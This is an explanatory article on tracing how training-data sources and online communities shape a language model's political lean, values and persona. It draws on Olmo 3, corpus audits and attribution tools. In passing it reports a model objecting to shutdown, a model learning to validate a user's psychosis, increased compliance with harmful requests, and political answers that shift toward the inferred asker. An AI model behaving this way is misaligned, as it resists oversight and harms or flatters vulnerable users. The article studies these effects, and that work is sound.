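# Tracing which online communities shaped a language model's expressed values and persona

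## What it means to trace a model's values to their sources

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and then train it further until it behaves like an assistant. If a user asks whether the state should pay for childcare, the assistant's answer will give some considerations more weight than others, in a fairly steady tone. The considerations it favours are its expressed values, and the steady character in which it answers is its persona. Most of the text behind both came from people who wrote in particular places, such as a subreddit, a fan forum, a newsroom or a circle of Wikipedia editors. Tracing a model's values means finding out which of these communities, if any, made the model answer as it does.

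If an assistant leans liberal when users ask it about policy, tracing that lean means finding out whether it came from internet forums, newspapers, Wikipedia, or the examples the developer prepared to train the assistant. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a lean in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 contested issues. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but Grok's did not. A lean can also change with the prompt. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on three tests, but their answers moved to the right when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican. Anyone who traces a lean therefore has to specify which answer to which prompt they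 mean, which attribution researchers call the query.

### From web text to assistant

Few companies publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 is a good model for following the training stages. The figures here come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76.1 per cent of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 per cent. Forum and newspaper pages are counted within the Common Crawl share and not listed separately. Mid-training continues the same prediction task on 100 billion tokens chosen more selectively, with a heavy share of maths, code and worked reasoning. Question-and-answer items that the developers generated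 from Reddit make up 5.9 per cent of these tokens. The model then trains on the same task with long documents.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations, each a request with a good reply. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.15 million prompts for this stage, and other models, including GPT-4.1, wrote many of the replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the preferred kind of reply more likely relative to the rejected kind. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote the rejected reply. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

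### Loss and gradient

All of these stages adjust the model by the same basic means. Suppose a forum post runs "Free childcare pays for itself", and the model has read as far as "pays for". If it gives the true next word a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A probability of 0.9 would have meant a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 a loss of 2.30. Loss measures how badly the text surprised the model, and the loss of a whole document is the average over its T tokens:

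loss(document) = −(1/T) × the sum over all tokens of log p(token | the tokens before it)

A model holds billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

In a model with a single parameter θ, the probability of the word "itself" in a forum post might be 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the gradient of the loss is −0.5. With a step size of 0.2, one training step raises θ to 0.1 and the probability to 0.525, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644. If the model's answer to whether the state should fund childcare also depends on θ, the same step shifts that answer too. During training, a post can affect an answer only by changing parameters on which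 the answer depends. If the model had already given "itself" a probability of 0.99, the gradient would have been −0.01, and training on the post would have changed θ and the answer very little.

The later stages of training have different objectives. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled re-run of the later training of a small OLMo 2 model, lists them. Mid-training uses prediction loss on all the text, and SFT uses it on the assistant's words only. DPO compares the two replies in a pair, and reinforcement learning uses a reward of ten times the verifier's score. Because the model doesn't imitate anyone's text during reinforcement learning, an investigator can trace a change from that stage only to the prompts, the scoring rule and what the model had already learned.

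### Presence, resemblance and influence

When someone says that an assistant "got its politics from Reddit", they may mean that its training data included Reddit posts, that it sounds like Reddit users, or that it would answer differently if it had never been trained on Reddit. These are claims of presence, resemblance and influence, and each needs different evidence.

Researchers can check whether a kind of text is present in a model's training data by examining the corpus. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled 473,837 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mix and used language models to classify them by political leaning. They found that 3.84 per cent were left-leaning, 2.17 per cent were right-leaning, and the rest were neutral or unpolitical. The supervised fine-tuning data had less political content but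 leaned further left, with about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. On a test set of news articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning pieces than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. These results show that left-leaning text as a class is present in the training data, but not whether text from any particular forum or newspaper is.

Resemblance is a match between output and text, either in the positions taken or in the wording. Classifiers use stylometric fingerprints to detect matches in wording and format. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of models with those of their training documents on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88, which they call associative rather than causal. The four pretraining and mid-training corpora in the study also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one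 will tend to match them all. If the communities within a corpus are nearly as similar on these issues, a correlation of stances will not distinguish the influence of forums from that of newspapers or Wikipedia.

Claiming that data influenced a model means comparing the actual model with a hypothetical one trained on different data. The difference between the two is the counterfactual effect. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes contributive sources, which helped cause the model's output, from corroborative sources, which support the output but may not be in the training data.

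A community's posts can be in a model's training data without resembling the model's answers or affecting them. For example, the crawl used to train the liberal-leaning assistant might include a forum of shop owners who oppose every new public programme. The assistant sounds nothing like them, and because thousands of other sites carry the same complaints, a model trained without the forum would give the same answers.

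Suppose a parents' forum opened in 2025. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, so an assistant trained only on that data could not have learned from the forum. The parents could still argue for free childcare in the same terms as the assistant, perhaps because they read newspapers that were also in its training data or because they paste in its answers. Even if the resemblance were nearly perfect, any influence would run from the model to the forum.

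A community can influence a model's values even if the model's answers don't resemble what the community writes. Suppose volunteers post tables of what nurseries charge in each town. The tables aren't liberal in tone, but a model that gives a liberal answer might have given the opposite one if it had never seen the prices. Research on real models offers a partial parallel. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) estimated which training passages most encouraged a model to object to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared phrases with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. For a model with 52 billion, they shared themes, such as a survival instinct, more than wording. These estimates come from influence functions, formulas that approximate the effect of retraining, so they suggest the pattern without proving it.

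A community can influence a model even when its own text is absent from the training data. The Olmo team scored web pages for quality with a small classifier, which was trained partly on threads from the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive as examples of good writing. That score helped decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. If the team had removed all of the subreddit's posts from the corpus, its members' taste would still have shaped the rest. A search of the corpus for those posts would never reveal this influence, though whether it affected the model's politics at all is a separate question.

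"Would answer differently without it" is also imprecise. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an influence claim is meaningless unless it specifies the behaviour measured, the change to the data, and how the altered model is produced. In a small image-classification test where they could compute influence accurately, changing only the assumed training process produced nearly unrelated rankings of the same examples. Removing a large forum also means the model trains on less text, which alone can change its behaviour. The experiments in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) show that this inflates the apparent influence of large datasets, and that training each model for the same number of steps avoids the problem. A fair estimate of the forums' influence therefore compares the assistant's answers with those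 it would give if other text had replaced the forums.

### Sufficient and necessary sources

A source can influence a model's values by being sufficient for a value, meaning that training on it produces the value, or necessary, meaning that the value would be missing without it.

Sufficiency is the easier of the two to test, since a researcher can take an existing model and train it on more text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), researchers gave two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra training on partisan news and partisan Reddit posts. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on the social scale of a political questionnaire from 2.97 to −3.03, from the conservative side to the liberal. Most of the other shifts were small. Forum text can therefore produce a liberal lean, at least when it is concentrated and added late in training. This doesn't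 show that forums produced the lean of an assistant whose training data had forum posts scattered through trillions of tokens.

Testing whether a source was necessary requires the opposite experiment, removing it, but redundancy can make the result misleading. Suppose forums, newspapers and Wikipedia each contain enough argument for public childcare to teach the assistant its position. Removing any one of them changes nothing, because the other two still teach it. Someone who adds up the three zero effects will conclude that none of this text mattered, although removing all three at once would make the position disappear. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that taking out one example removes only the information unique to it, while whatever it shares with other examples remains. Redundancy also makes gradients smaller, since the model already predicts most of the thousandth article with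 a familiar argument, and training on that article barely changes it.

Estimates that take less compute also become less accurate when many documents contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible for each answer. An attribution method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time when each fact had one document, but when each fact had fifty, fewer than a tenth of the right ones reached the top fifty. The score of another method, EK-FAC, fell less, from 0.70 to 0.45. A political lean probably has far more sources than an invented fact, and they overlap with everything else people write about politics.

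Retraining is also expensive. The Olmo team puts the training of its 32-billion-parameter model at 56 days and roughly $2.75 million, so retraining it once without each of the three pretraining sources would come to more than $8 million. Each retraining would also need repeating, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The developer's own examples are much cheaper to test, since post-training took only about nine of the 56 days, but even a clean result there could mislead. Ceron and colleagues found that before post-training, Olmo 3 gave weak and inconsistent answers that already pointed in the same political direction as its answers afterward. The SFT examples may therefore be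 necessary for the model to express a clear opinion without being the source of its lean.

### Who needs which claim

*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists accountability, fair compensation and the diagnosis of bias among the reasons to trace outputs back to data. A developer who wants to remove such a bias needs evidence of influence, specifically that taking out or rebalancing some text would work. Researchers who explain how values form also need evidence of influence, but resemblance is enough to describe whose opinions a model echoes.

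What regulators need to trace depends on the rule. The White House mandate of July 2025 that government contractors supply "ideologically neutral" AI concerns what the model says, which an inspector could check without tracing anything. Enforcing a duty to disclose training sources requires showing which sources were in the training data, and holding a particular source responsible for the model's lean requires showing that the source influenced it.

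Communities want different things, so they need different evidence. Forum members who object that a company used their posts without asking need only show presence, meaning that the posts were in the training data. Members who want payment in proportion to what their writing contributed need to show influence, measured for the forum as a whole. If other sources overlap with the forum, its influence score could be near zero even though its text helped teach the model.

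## Online communities in the training data

To measure what a forum contributed to a model, researchers must first decide which documents came from that forum. A source community is a group of people who write in the same online place or for the same campaign, such as the members of a subreddit or a circle of Wikipedia editors. In sociolinguistic terms, it is a community of practice that produces text. *Conditional Language Models for Community-Level Linguistic Variation* (Noble and Bernardy, 2022) distinguishes communities of practice, whose members engage with one another in a common activity, from speech communities, which can be as large as all speakers of English.

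People who write about the same topic may belong to different communities. Noble and Bernardy trained small language models on 20.4 million messages from 510 subreddits, representing each subreddit with 16 adjustable numbers. Subreddits with similar language ended up with similar numbers. Noble and Bernardy then compared these numbers with another set based only on which users post where. r/exmormon and r/Catholicism were close in language but not in membership, because one is for people who have left a church and the other is for people who practise in one. An investigator using a classifier that labels both "religion" can't tell which of them taught a model to speak well or badly of churches. r/running and r/Coffee showed the reverse, with similar membership but different language.

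A web domain is also a poor stand-in for a community. Reddit is one domain with thousands of communities, and BlogSpot hosts many unrelated bloggers, while a single campaign may spread its writing over dozens of sites. Text format is even less informative, because a question followed by replies looks much the same on a parents' forum and a gun owners' forum.

Demographic groups are easy to confuse with communities because the two overlap. In *Dolma*, the paper describing the open corpus of that name, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) checked whether their filter for toxic language was unfair to any national variety of English. They used comments from subreddits about particular places and assumed that most commenters lived there, which they called a crude proxy. The proxy was good enough for testing a filter, but a country's subreddit contains the views of people who choose to post in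 it, and they may differ a lot from the rest of the population.

### Quoted, edited and rewritten text

Suppose a member of a parents' forum writes a long post about nursery fees, and a blogger reproduces it. The forum is still the source community, because the member wrote the post there for its readers and the blogger only chose to quote it. To find out how a model would answer without the forum, an investigator would have to remove the blog's copy from the training data too.

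The address stored with a document doesn't always show whether the text has been copied or which copy is the original. To build the web part of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact duplicates, which cut 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. Among near-duplicates, they kept the page with the latest crawl date. They then removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words) from within pages, leaving at least one occurrence. As a result, if a blogger copied a forum page almost whole, the corpus may hold the text only under the blog's address. A long passage that the blogger quoted may also remain in the blog post but be missing from the forum page.

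A Wikipedia campaign raises a different problem. If twenty supporters of public childcare coordinate to rewrite parts of the relevant article, they are a source community by the definition above, but they contribute only a few sentences to a document that hundreds of other people also wrote. Dolma's Wikipedia text comes from a snapshot of 20 March 2023, and each article's URL identifies the article but not its editors. An investigator can still recover the campaign's sentences from Wikipedia's edit history, which is outside the corpus and shows which account made each change. Deletions are harder to handle. If the campaign removed a paragraph on costs, no method that scores documents could score the missing paragraph.

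When another model rewrites a community's posts, it separates their information from their wording. For Olmo 3's mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues chose subreddits they considered academically relevant and had GPT-4o mini turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a pipeline of this kind, built from the same archive of Reddit posts as Dolma's. Its prompt limited GPT-4o mini to academic questions, so a thread in which parents argue about whether the state owes them childcare might produce a question about subsidy rates, or no question at all.

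It makes sense to credit the subreddit with the information in such an item and GPT-4o mini with the phrasing. The developers also shaped the item through their choice of subreddits and their instructions. In a trial run on 10 billion tokens, replacing half of the web text with these items raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by three points. This is the counterfactual effect of all the items together, and it was measured on knowledge rather than values. Isolating one subreddit's contribution would require removing its threads before the rewriting and training again.

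### What the corpora record

Open corpora label a document by where the developers got it, and sometimes by little else. The labeling varies considerably between corpora. For example, Dolma, Dolma 3 and The Pile each treat Reddit differently.

The Allen Institute for AI's August 2023 datasheet for Dolma listed no Reddit source (Ai2, 2023). The version that Soldaini and colleagues describe includes 377 million Reddit posts and comments, which make up about 9 per cent of its documents and 3 per cent of its tokens. Each post and each comment is a separate document, because small test models did better on text in this form than on whole threads. A reply therefore appears in the training data without the post or comment it answers.

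The filters also changed how the data represents each subreddit. Soldaini and colleagues removed comments under 500 characters, comments with fewer than three net votes, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits. The remaining comments are longer and were approved of by other readers, so jokes, quick agreement and unpopular opinions are probably less common in the data than on Reddit.

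Dolma's metadata includes the subreddit and thread of each Reddit document, so a researcher can regroup the documents by community. According to the datasheet, authorship information is unavailable for the vast majority of documents in the corpus. Some copies of the corpus also omit subreddit names. The version that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, offers for download includes only an identifier, the text, the source and two dates for each document. Retrieving the original posts isn't simple either, since Pushshift, the project that archived them, stopped distributing them after Reddit changed its terms.

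Dolma 3 has no separate Reddit source in pretraining. Any Reddit pages in it would have come from the general web crawl, and their URLs would still contain the subreddit's name. The fields shown for the corpus on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, include each page's URL, crawl date, topic label and number of exact duplicates. The number of duplicates doesn't show where the copies appeared. Ettinger and colleagues also reduced each page to plain text, so the breaks between posts on a forum page survive only if the text itself marks them. The Wikipedia data is the same as in Dolma 1.7, since Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* page directs users to that version for it.

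Reddit users contributed to The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, mainly by recommending web pages. One component, OpenWebText2, consists of pages that Reddit posts linked to. Its *Dataset Replication* page lists the metadata saved with each of them, including the URL, the domain and the subreddits where the link appeared. According to its *WebText Background* page, the cleaned version uses only posts with a score of at least three. A newspaper article shared in two rival political subreddits would be listed under both, although neither group wrote it. Ceron and colleagues note that the metadata for The Pile as a whole lacks even the source domains.

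The records are still good enough to identify Dolma's subreddits, single-community websites and Wikipedia articles. For most of the web text, they identify only a page, and researchers have to infer the community from it.

### Which documents lean left, and where they came from

Early work on the origins of models' opinions compared models with people instead of examining the training data. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from US opinion surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models matched the general population poorly, and those trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and better-off respondents. This is evidence that the models' opinions resemble those of certain demographic groups, but it does not show whether particular online communities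 shaped them.

Researchers have since found that the match depends partly on who seems to be asking, and some have begun to study the training data. Ceron and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who retrieved training documents on 32 US Supreme Court cases and found that models' political leanings on those issues correlated strongly with the leanings of the documents. In their own, broader study, Ceron and colleagues analysed OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because the three share no training datasets.

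The researchers left out datasets of code and randomly sampled most of the others, reading through each dataset once and giving every document an equal chance of selection. To check that the samples were large enough, they sampled OLMo 2's pretraining mix twice. Left-leaning documents made up 4.1 per cent of the first sample of 100,000 and 4.3 per cent of the second sample of 200,000, while right-leaning documents made up 1.5 and 1.6 per cent, so sampling error is not a serious concern.

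The classifier was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model instructed to label each document left, neutral or right by its language, position and framing. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 4,434 articles from popular US news sites, which two experts had rated for political leaning and a third person had adjudicated. It agreed with the human label 75 per cent of the time. It was correct for 65 per cent of the articles it labelled left and 72 per cent of those it labelled right, and it identified 66 per cent of the articles on each side. It labelled most of the others neutral and seldom confused the two sides, labelling 5.6 per cent of right-leaning articles as left and 1.4 per cent of left-leaning ones as right.

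Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The ratios below follow from the counts that Ceron and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 mix | Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2 mid-training | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 200,000 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.3 |
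| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 200,000 | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 2 fine-tuning | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 2 preference training | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

The upper end of the study's 2.3 to 12 range thus comes from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining and mid-training text, which makes up nearly all of a model's training data, stays between 2.3 and 3.1.

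Those lower ratios are less reliable than they look. On the news test, the classifier labelled 14.1 per cent of neutral articles as left and 5.5 per cent as right, or 2.6 wrong "left" labels for each wrong "right" one. A corpus of entirely neutral documents could therefore produce about the imbalance in the table. The classifier must mislabel neutral pages less often on the ordinary web than in news, since it labelled under 6 per cent of the OLMo 2 mix as political. But more than nine in ten documents are neutral, so even a low error rate would add many false labels. These could easily outweigh the classifier's tendency to miss slightly more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones.

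As a second check that doesn't depend on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets whose leaning human raters had already established. They found 2,624 from left-leaning outlets in the OLMo 2 sample and 486 from right-leaning ones. Most outlets on their list lean left, so they gave the right-leaning ones extra weight. The left-leaning share was then 59 per cent in the OLMo 2 mix, 62 per cent in RefinedWeb and 65 per cent in Dolmino. This text, or at least its news, probably does lean left, but it is uncertain by how much.

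Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also came from different kinds of sites. BlogSpot and WordPress contributed the most political documents overall. Among the 25 most common domains, blogs supplied 17 per cent of the right-leaning documents and 12 per cent of the left-leaning ones in the OLMo 2 mix, and 21 per cent and 7 per cent in Dolmino. Prominent news outlets supplied 11 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 7 per cent of the right-leaning ones in the OLMo 2 mix, and 14 per cent and 1 per cent in Dolmino. *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the largest left-leaning sources. Among right-leaning sources, FreeRepublic and Townhall were more prominent than the traditional press, and the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia stood out in Dolmino.

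The study comes closest to naming communities in this list, but only some of the entries are communities. FreeRepublic is a discussion forum and Conservapedia is a wiki with its own editors, so each domain roughly corresponds to one community. BlogSpot and WordPress are hosting services. From the fact that a fifth of the right-leaning documents came from such services, an investigator can learn how the writers published, but very little about who they were or whether they read each other.

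Ceron and colleagues also had GPT-5 summarise groups of documents on the same subject. On climate, the right-leaning texts stressed economic stability and national sovereignty, while the left-leaning texts stressed urgency, scientific authority and fairness. Considerations like these make up a model's expressed values, so a model could learn more from a corpus than a position for or against a policy.

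### A correlation over eight issues

To connect the documents to the models, Ceron and colleagues compared their stances on eight broad policy issues, such as a larger welfare state and stricter limits on migration. For the models they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One is that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model in 72 versions, 30 times each, and computed

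model stance = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree)

They then averaged over the statements on each issue, giving more weight to those on which the model answered consistently. For the documents, they took those already labelled left or right and had a language model judge whether each one supported or opposed the eight policies:

document stance = (support − oppose) / (support + oppose)

In the OLMo 2 mix, 32 per cent of these documents supported a larger welfare state and 4 per cent opposed it, which gives (0.32 − 0.04) / 0.36, or 0.78. This second classifier is less reliable than the first. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on a test set of 200 documents, and the classifier's average accuracy score (macro-F1) against their labels was 0.65, with a low of 0.53 on law and order.

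Each model and each dataset then has eight numbers, and the correlation between the two sets averages 0.87. It is 0.88 for OLMo 2 and its pretraining mix, 0.93 after both fine-tuning and preference training, 0.82 for Falcon 2, and 0.63 for Pythia, which is not statistically significant. Five of the seven pairs in the average come from OLMo 2 at different stages, so they aren't independent confirmations. With only eight points, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.87 is also wide, running from about 0.43 to 0.98 by the usual formula.

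A larger set of issues would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't fix the main difficulty, which is that the corpora are almost interchangeable. The stances in The Pile and in the OLMo 2 mix correlate at 0.99. If two corpora correlate at b, and a model correlates with one of them at a, then its correlation with the other has to lie within these limits:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.88 and b = 0.99, that is 0.87 ± 0.07. OLMo 2 must therefore correlate with The Pile at between 0.80 and 0.94, although it never trained on The Pile. Nobody could tell from the correlations alone which corpus the model had learned from.

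The models and the pretraining documents differ on one issue, an open foreign policy, which the models support and the documents lean slightly against. Ceron and colleagues suggest that the two measurements cover different topics, because the statements used to test the models are mostly about the European Union, while the documents are mostly about matters such as the Middle East, Russia and US trade. Support and opposition in the OLMo 2 mix both round to 5 per cent, so the documents are almost evenly split. Still, the mismatch in topics shows that a broad heading can group a question with documents that have little to do with it, and this could happen on other issues without changing the sign of the result.

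Ceron and colleagues grant that the correlation "does not establish causality", but they also call it strong evidence that the composition of training data is a key factor in what models say. The study's design doesn't support that claim, because testing the effect of composition requires corpora that differ in it, and these corpora hardly differ on the issues in question. The result is consistent with the view that models absorb the politics of the web as a whole, but it can't be used to work out how much any particular forum, newspaper or group of editors contributed.

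### Verbatim matches

A more direct approach is to search the training data for the model's actual words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this in seconds for the OLMo 2 models, across 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training.

The tracing program uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase therefore sit next to each other, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. For each word in the model's answer, the program finds where the answer from that word onward would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest beginning with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match. The program discards any match that lies inside a longer one and doesn't let matches run past the end of a sentence.

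Most of what remains is ordinary phrasing, so OLMoTrace keeps only the least predictable matches, which are those with the lowest scores. A match's score is the product of its tokens' frequencies in the training data. For example, three tokens that account for one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of all tokens would score 10⁻⁹. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, OLMoTrace keeps 23 matches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the whole answer.

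A match proves that the words were in the training data, and for web pages the user can usually open the document and see its URL. If the URL belongs to a forum, text from that forum was in the data. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool traced the phrase to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But Bilbo shouts that line in the first *Hobbit* film, and many reviews, jokes and captions repeat it. The model could have learned it from any of these, or put the five common words together on its own. The tool displays only ten documents, so the fan fiction may have been selected by chance.

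Exact matching also overlooks text that a model learned from and reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that when variables in code had been renamed, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a method that compares overall patterns, at least for passages of more than 15 tokens. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other programs also contained. Opinions are easier to reword than code, so exact matching could miss a community whose arguments a model repeats in its own words.

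A further obstacle to tracing values is that the part of an answer that expresses a judgement may be very short. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by the largest OLMo 2 model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision, partly because a decision takes up few words. If someone asks whether the state should pay for childcare and the model answers "yes", there is nothing distinctive to search for, and the phrases that do match come from the sentences around it.

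## Expressed values and persona, and when in training they form

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which follows Olmo 3 through its training stages, defines values as "normative considerations that influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry", a definition taken from earlier research on real conversations with Claude. One assistant may support free childcare because it gives children an equal start, and another because it lets parents work. They take the same position, but their arguments may come from different communities. A one-word answer gives an investigator no argument to search for, so tracing a value starts with measuring it over many answers.

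Some researchers instead measure the positions a model takes on issues. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had models answer 550 questions five times each, covering 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and took the average for each topic as the model's value on it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses broader categories, placing models and World Values Survey respondents on the same ten dimensions so researchers can compare a model with a population.

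Professed values are those a model describes when asked about itself. A model may describe itself as honest and still write a misleading memo for a user who insists on one. *Pressure Reveals Character* therefore tests 24 models in 904 scenarios, with conflicting instructions and pressure that builds over several turns, instead of relying on their self-descriptions. A developer's published rules are separate from both a model's professed values and its behavior, because they record what the developer wants. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's rules into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197 to check models against them.

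A persona is broader than a single value because it stays recognisable across tasks, whether the user wants help with a tax form or a poem. A habit is narrower than a value. For example, a model might refuse every request that mentions drugs, and this habit can be mistaken for concern about health, the law or children, depending on the request.

### A test made of conflicting values

The Olmo study uses a test from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in ordinary use. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 then wrote user requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve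 IT costs. Doing exactly as asked serves "task adherence", while a more careful answer serves "business optimization".

For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). A language model then placed the actual reply on both scales. Zhang and colleagues did this for twelve leading models and kept requests on which the scores differed widely, with a standard deviation of at least 1.5 for one of the values. After they thinned out similar requests, 43,960 remained. This selection suits their purpose of finding gaps in developers' rules, but it leaves out requests on which the twelve models agreed. If all twelve had learned some value from the same web text, the test would contain few requests about it.

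The Olmo study groups the 3,307 values into 265 and ranks them with a Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank chess players from their games. Each request is a match, and the value with the higher score on its scale wins. Every value i gets a strength sᵢ such that

P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

and the fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose "mental health sensitivity" meets "playfulness & humor" in 100 requests and wins 80 of them. The best-fitting gap between their strengths is ln(80/20), or 1.39. If sensitivity wins only 60 after the next training stage, the gap shrinks to ln(60/40), or 0.41.

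The formula also compares values that were never tested against each other. If humour beats "luxury" two to one, then sensitivity, which beat humour four to one, should beat luxury eight to one. The ranking depends heavily on such indirect comparisons, because 265 values form 34,980 pairs and the test has little more than one request per pair. All strengths are relative, so a value can rise in the ranking only if others fall.

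### Olmo 3's values stage by stage

The study tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct at five points: as a base model, after SFT on reasoning, then after SFT on assistant conversations, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The ranking of values changed most during SFT on assistant conversations and during DPO. It changed less during SFT on reasoning and least during reinforcement learning, probably because the rewards at that stage depend on answers a program can check.

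Safety-related values ranked low in the base model, as expected, since it continues whatever text it gets, including harmful requests. The SFT data included examples written for safety, and after SFT, values such as "age & developmental appropriateness" and "trauma responsiveness" rose. DPO lowered them again in favour of values such as "goal orientation", "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". In one case, the model learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis, which the developers presumably did not want, since they chose the DPO data to improve the model.

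Only one training stage separates neighbouring checkpoints, so comparing them gives good evidence that the stage caused a change, but doesn't show which of its documents were responsible. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly found that Olmo's DPO data made models comply more with harmful requests. According to Ai2, Goodfire could change one component of the pipeline at a time and measure the effect against the official checkpoints.

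### The refusal confounder

The safety-related values moved together partly because of the test itself. For some values, the most favourable reply is usually a refusal. For example, a model shows the most respect for "intellectual property rights" by declining the request. The Olmo study therefore gives each value a refusal score, which is the share of that value's level-6 sample replies that are refusals.

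Among the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the Claude models' value rankings correlated strongly with these refusal scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 showed strong negative correlations. Much of the apparent difference in character may therefore be a difference in how readily the models refuse. An investigator might wrongly attribute a high score for intellectual property to a community that cares about copyright, when refusals about weapons caused it.

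To repair the test, the study generated new requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and sample replies without refusals. The values on the new test were still correlated along the same divide between safe and unsafe, though less strongly, which suggests that a broader tendency towards caution connects them. The study also found two main directions in how two models represent the values internally, one from safe to unsafe and the other from emotion to logic. So the 265 values probably reflect far fewer separate traits to trace.

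### Positions learned in post-training

In experiments that measure models' positions, SFT consistently has a large effect, but the results for preference training differ. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two public SFT datasets. With WildChat, which consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 in the smallest Llama model and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. With Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15. They attribute the WildChat result to GPT-3.5's tendency towards neutral answers. If they are right, the neutrality came directly from another model, even though people wrote the questions.

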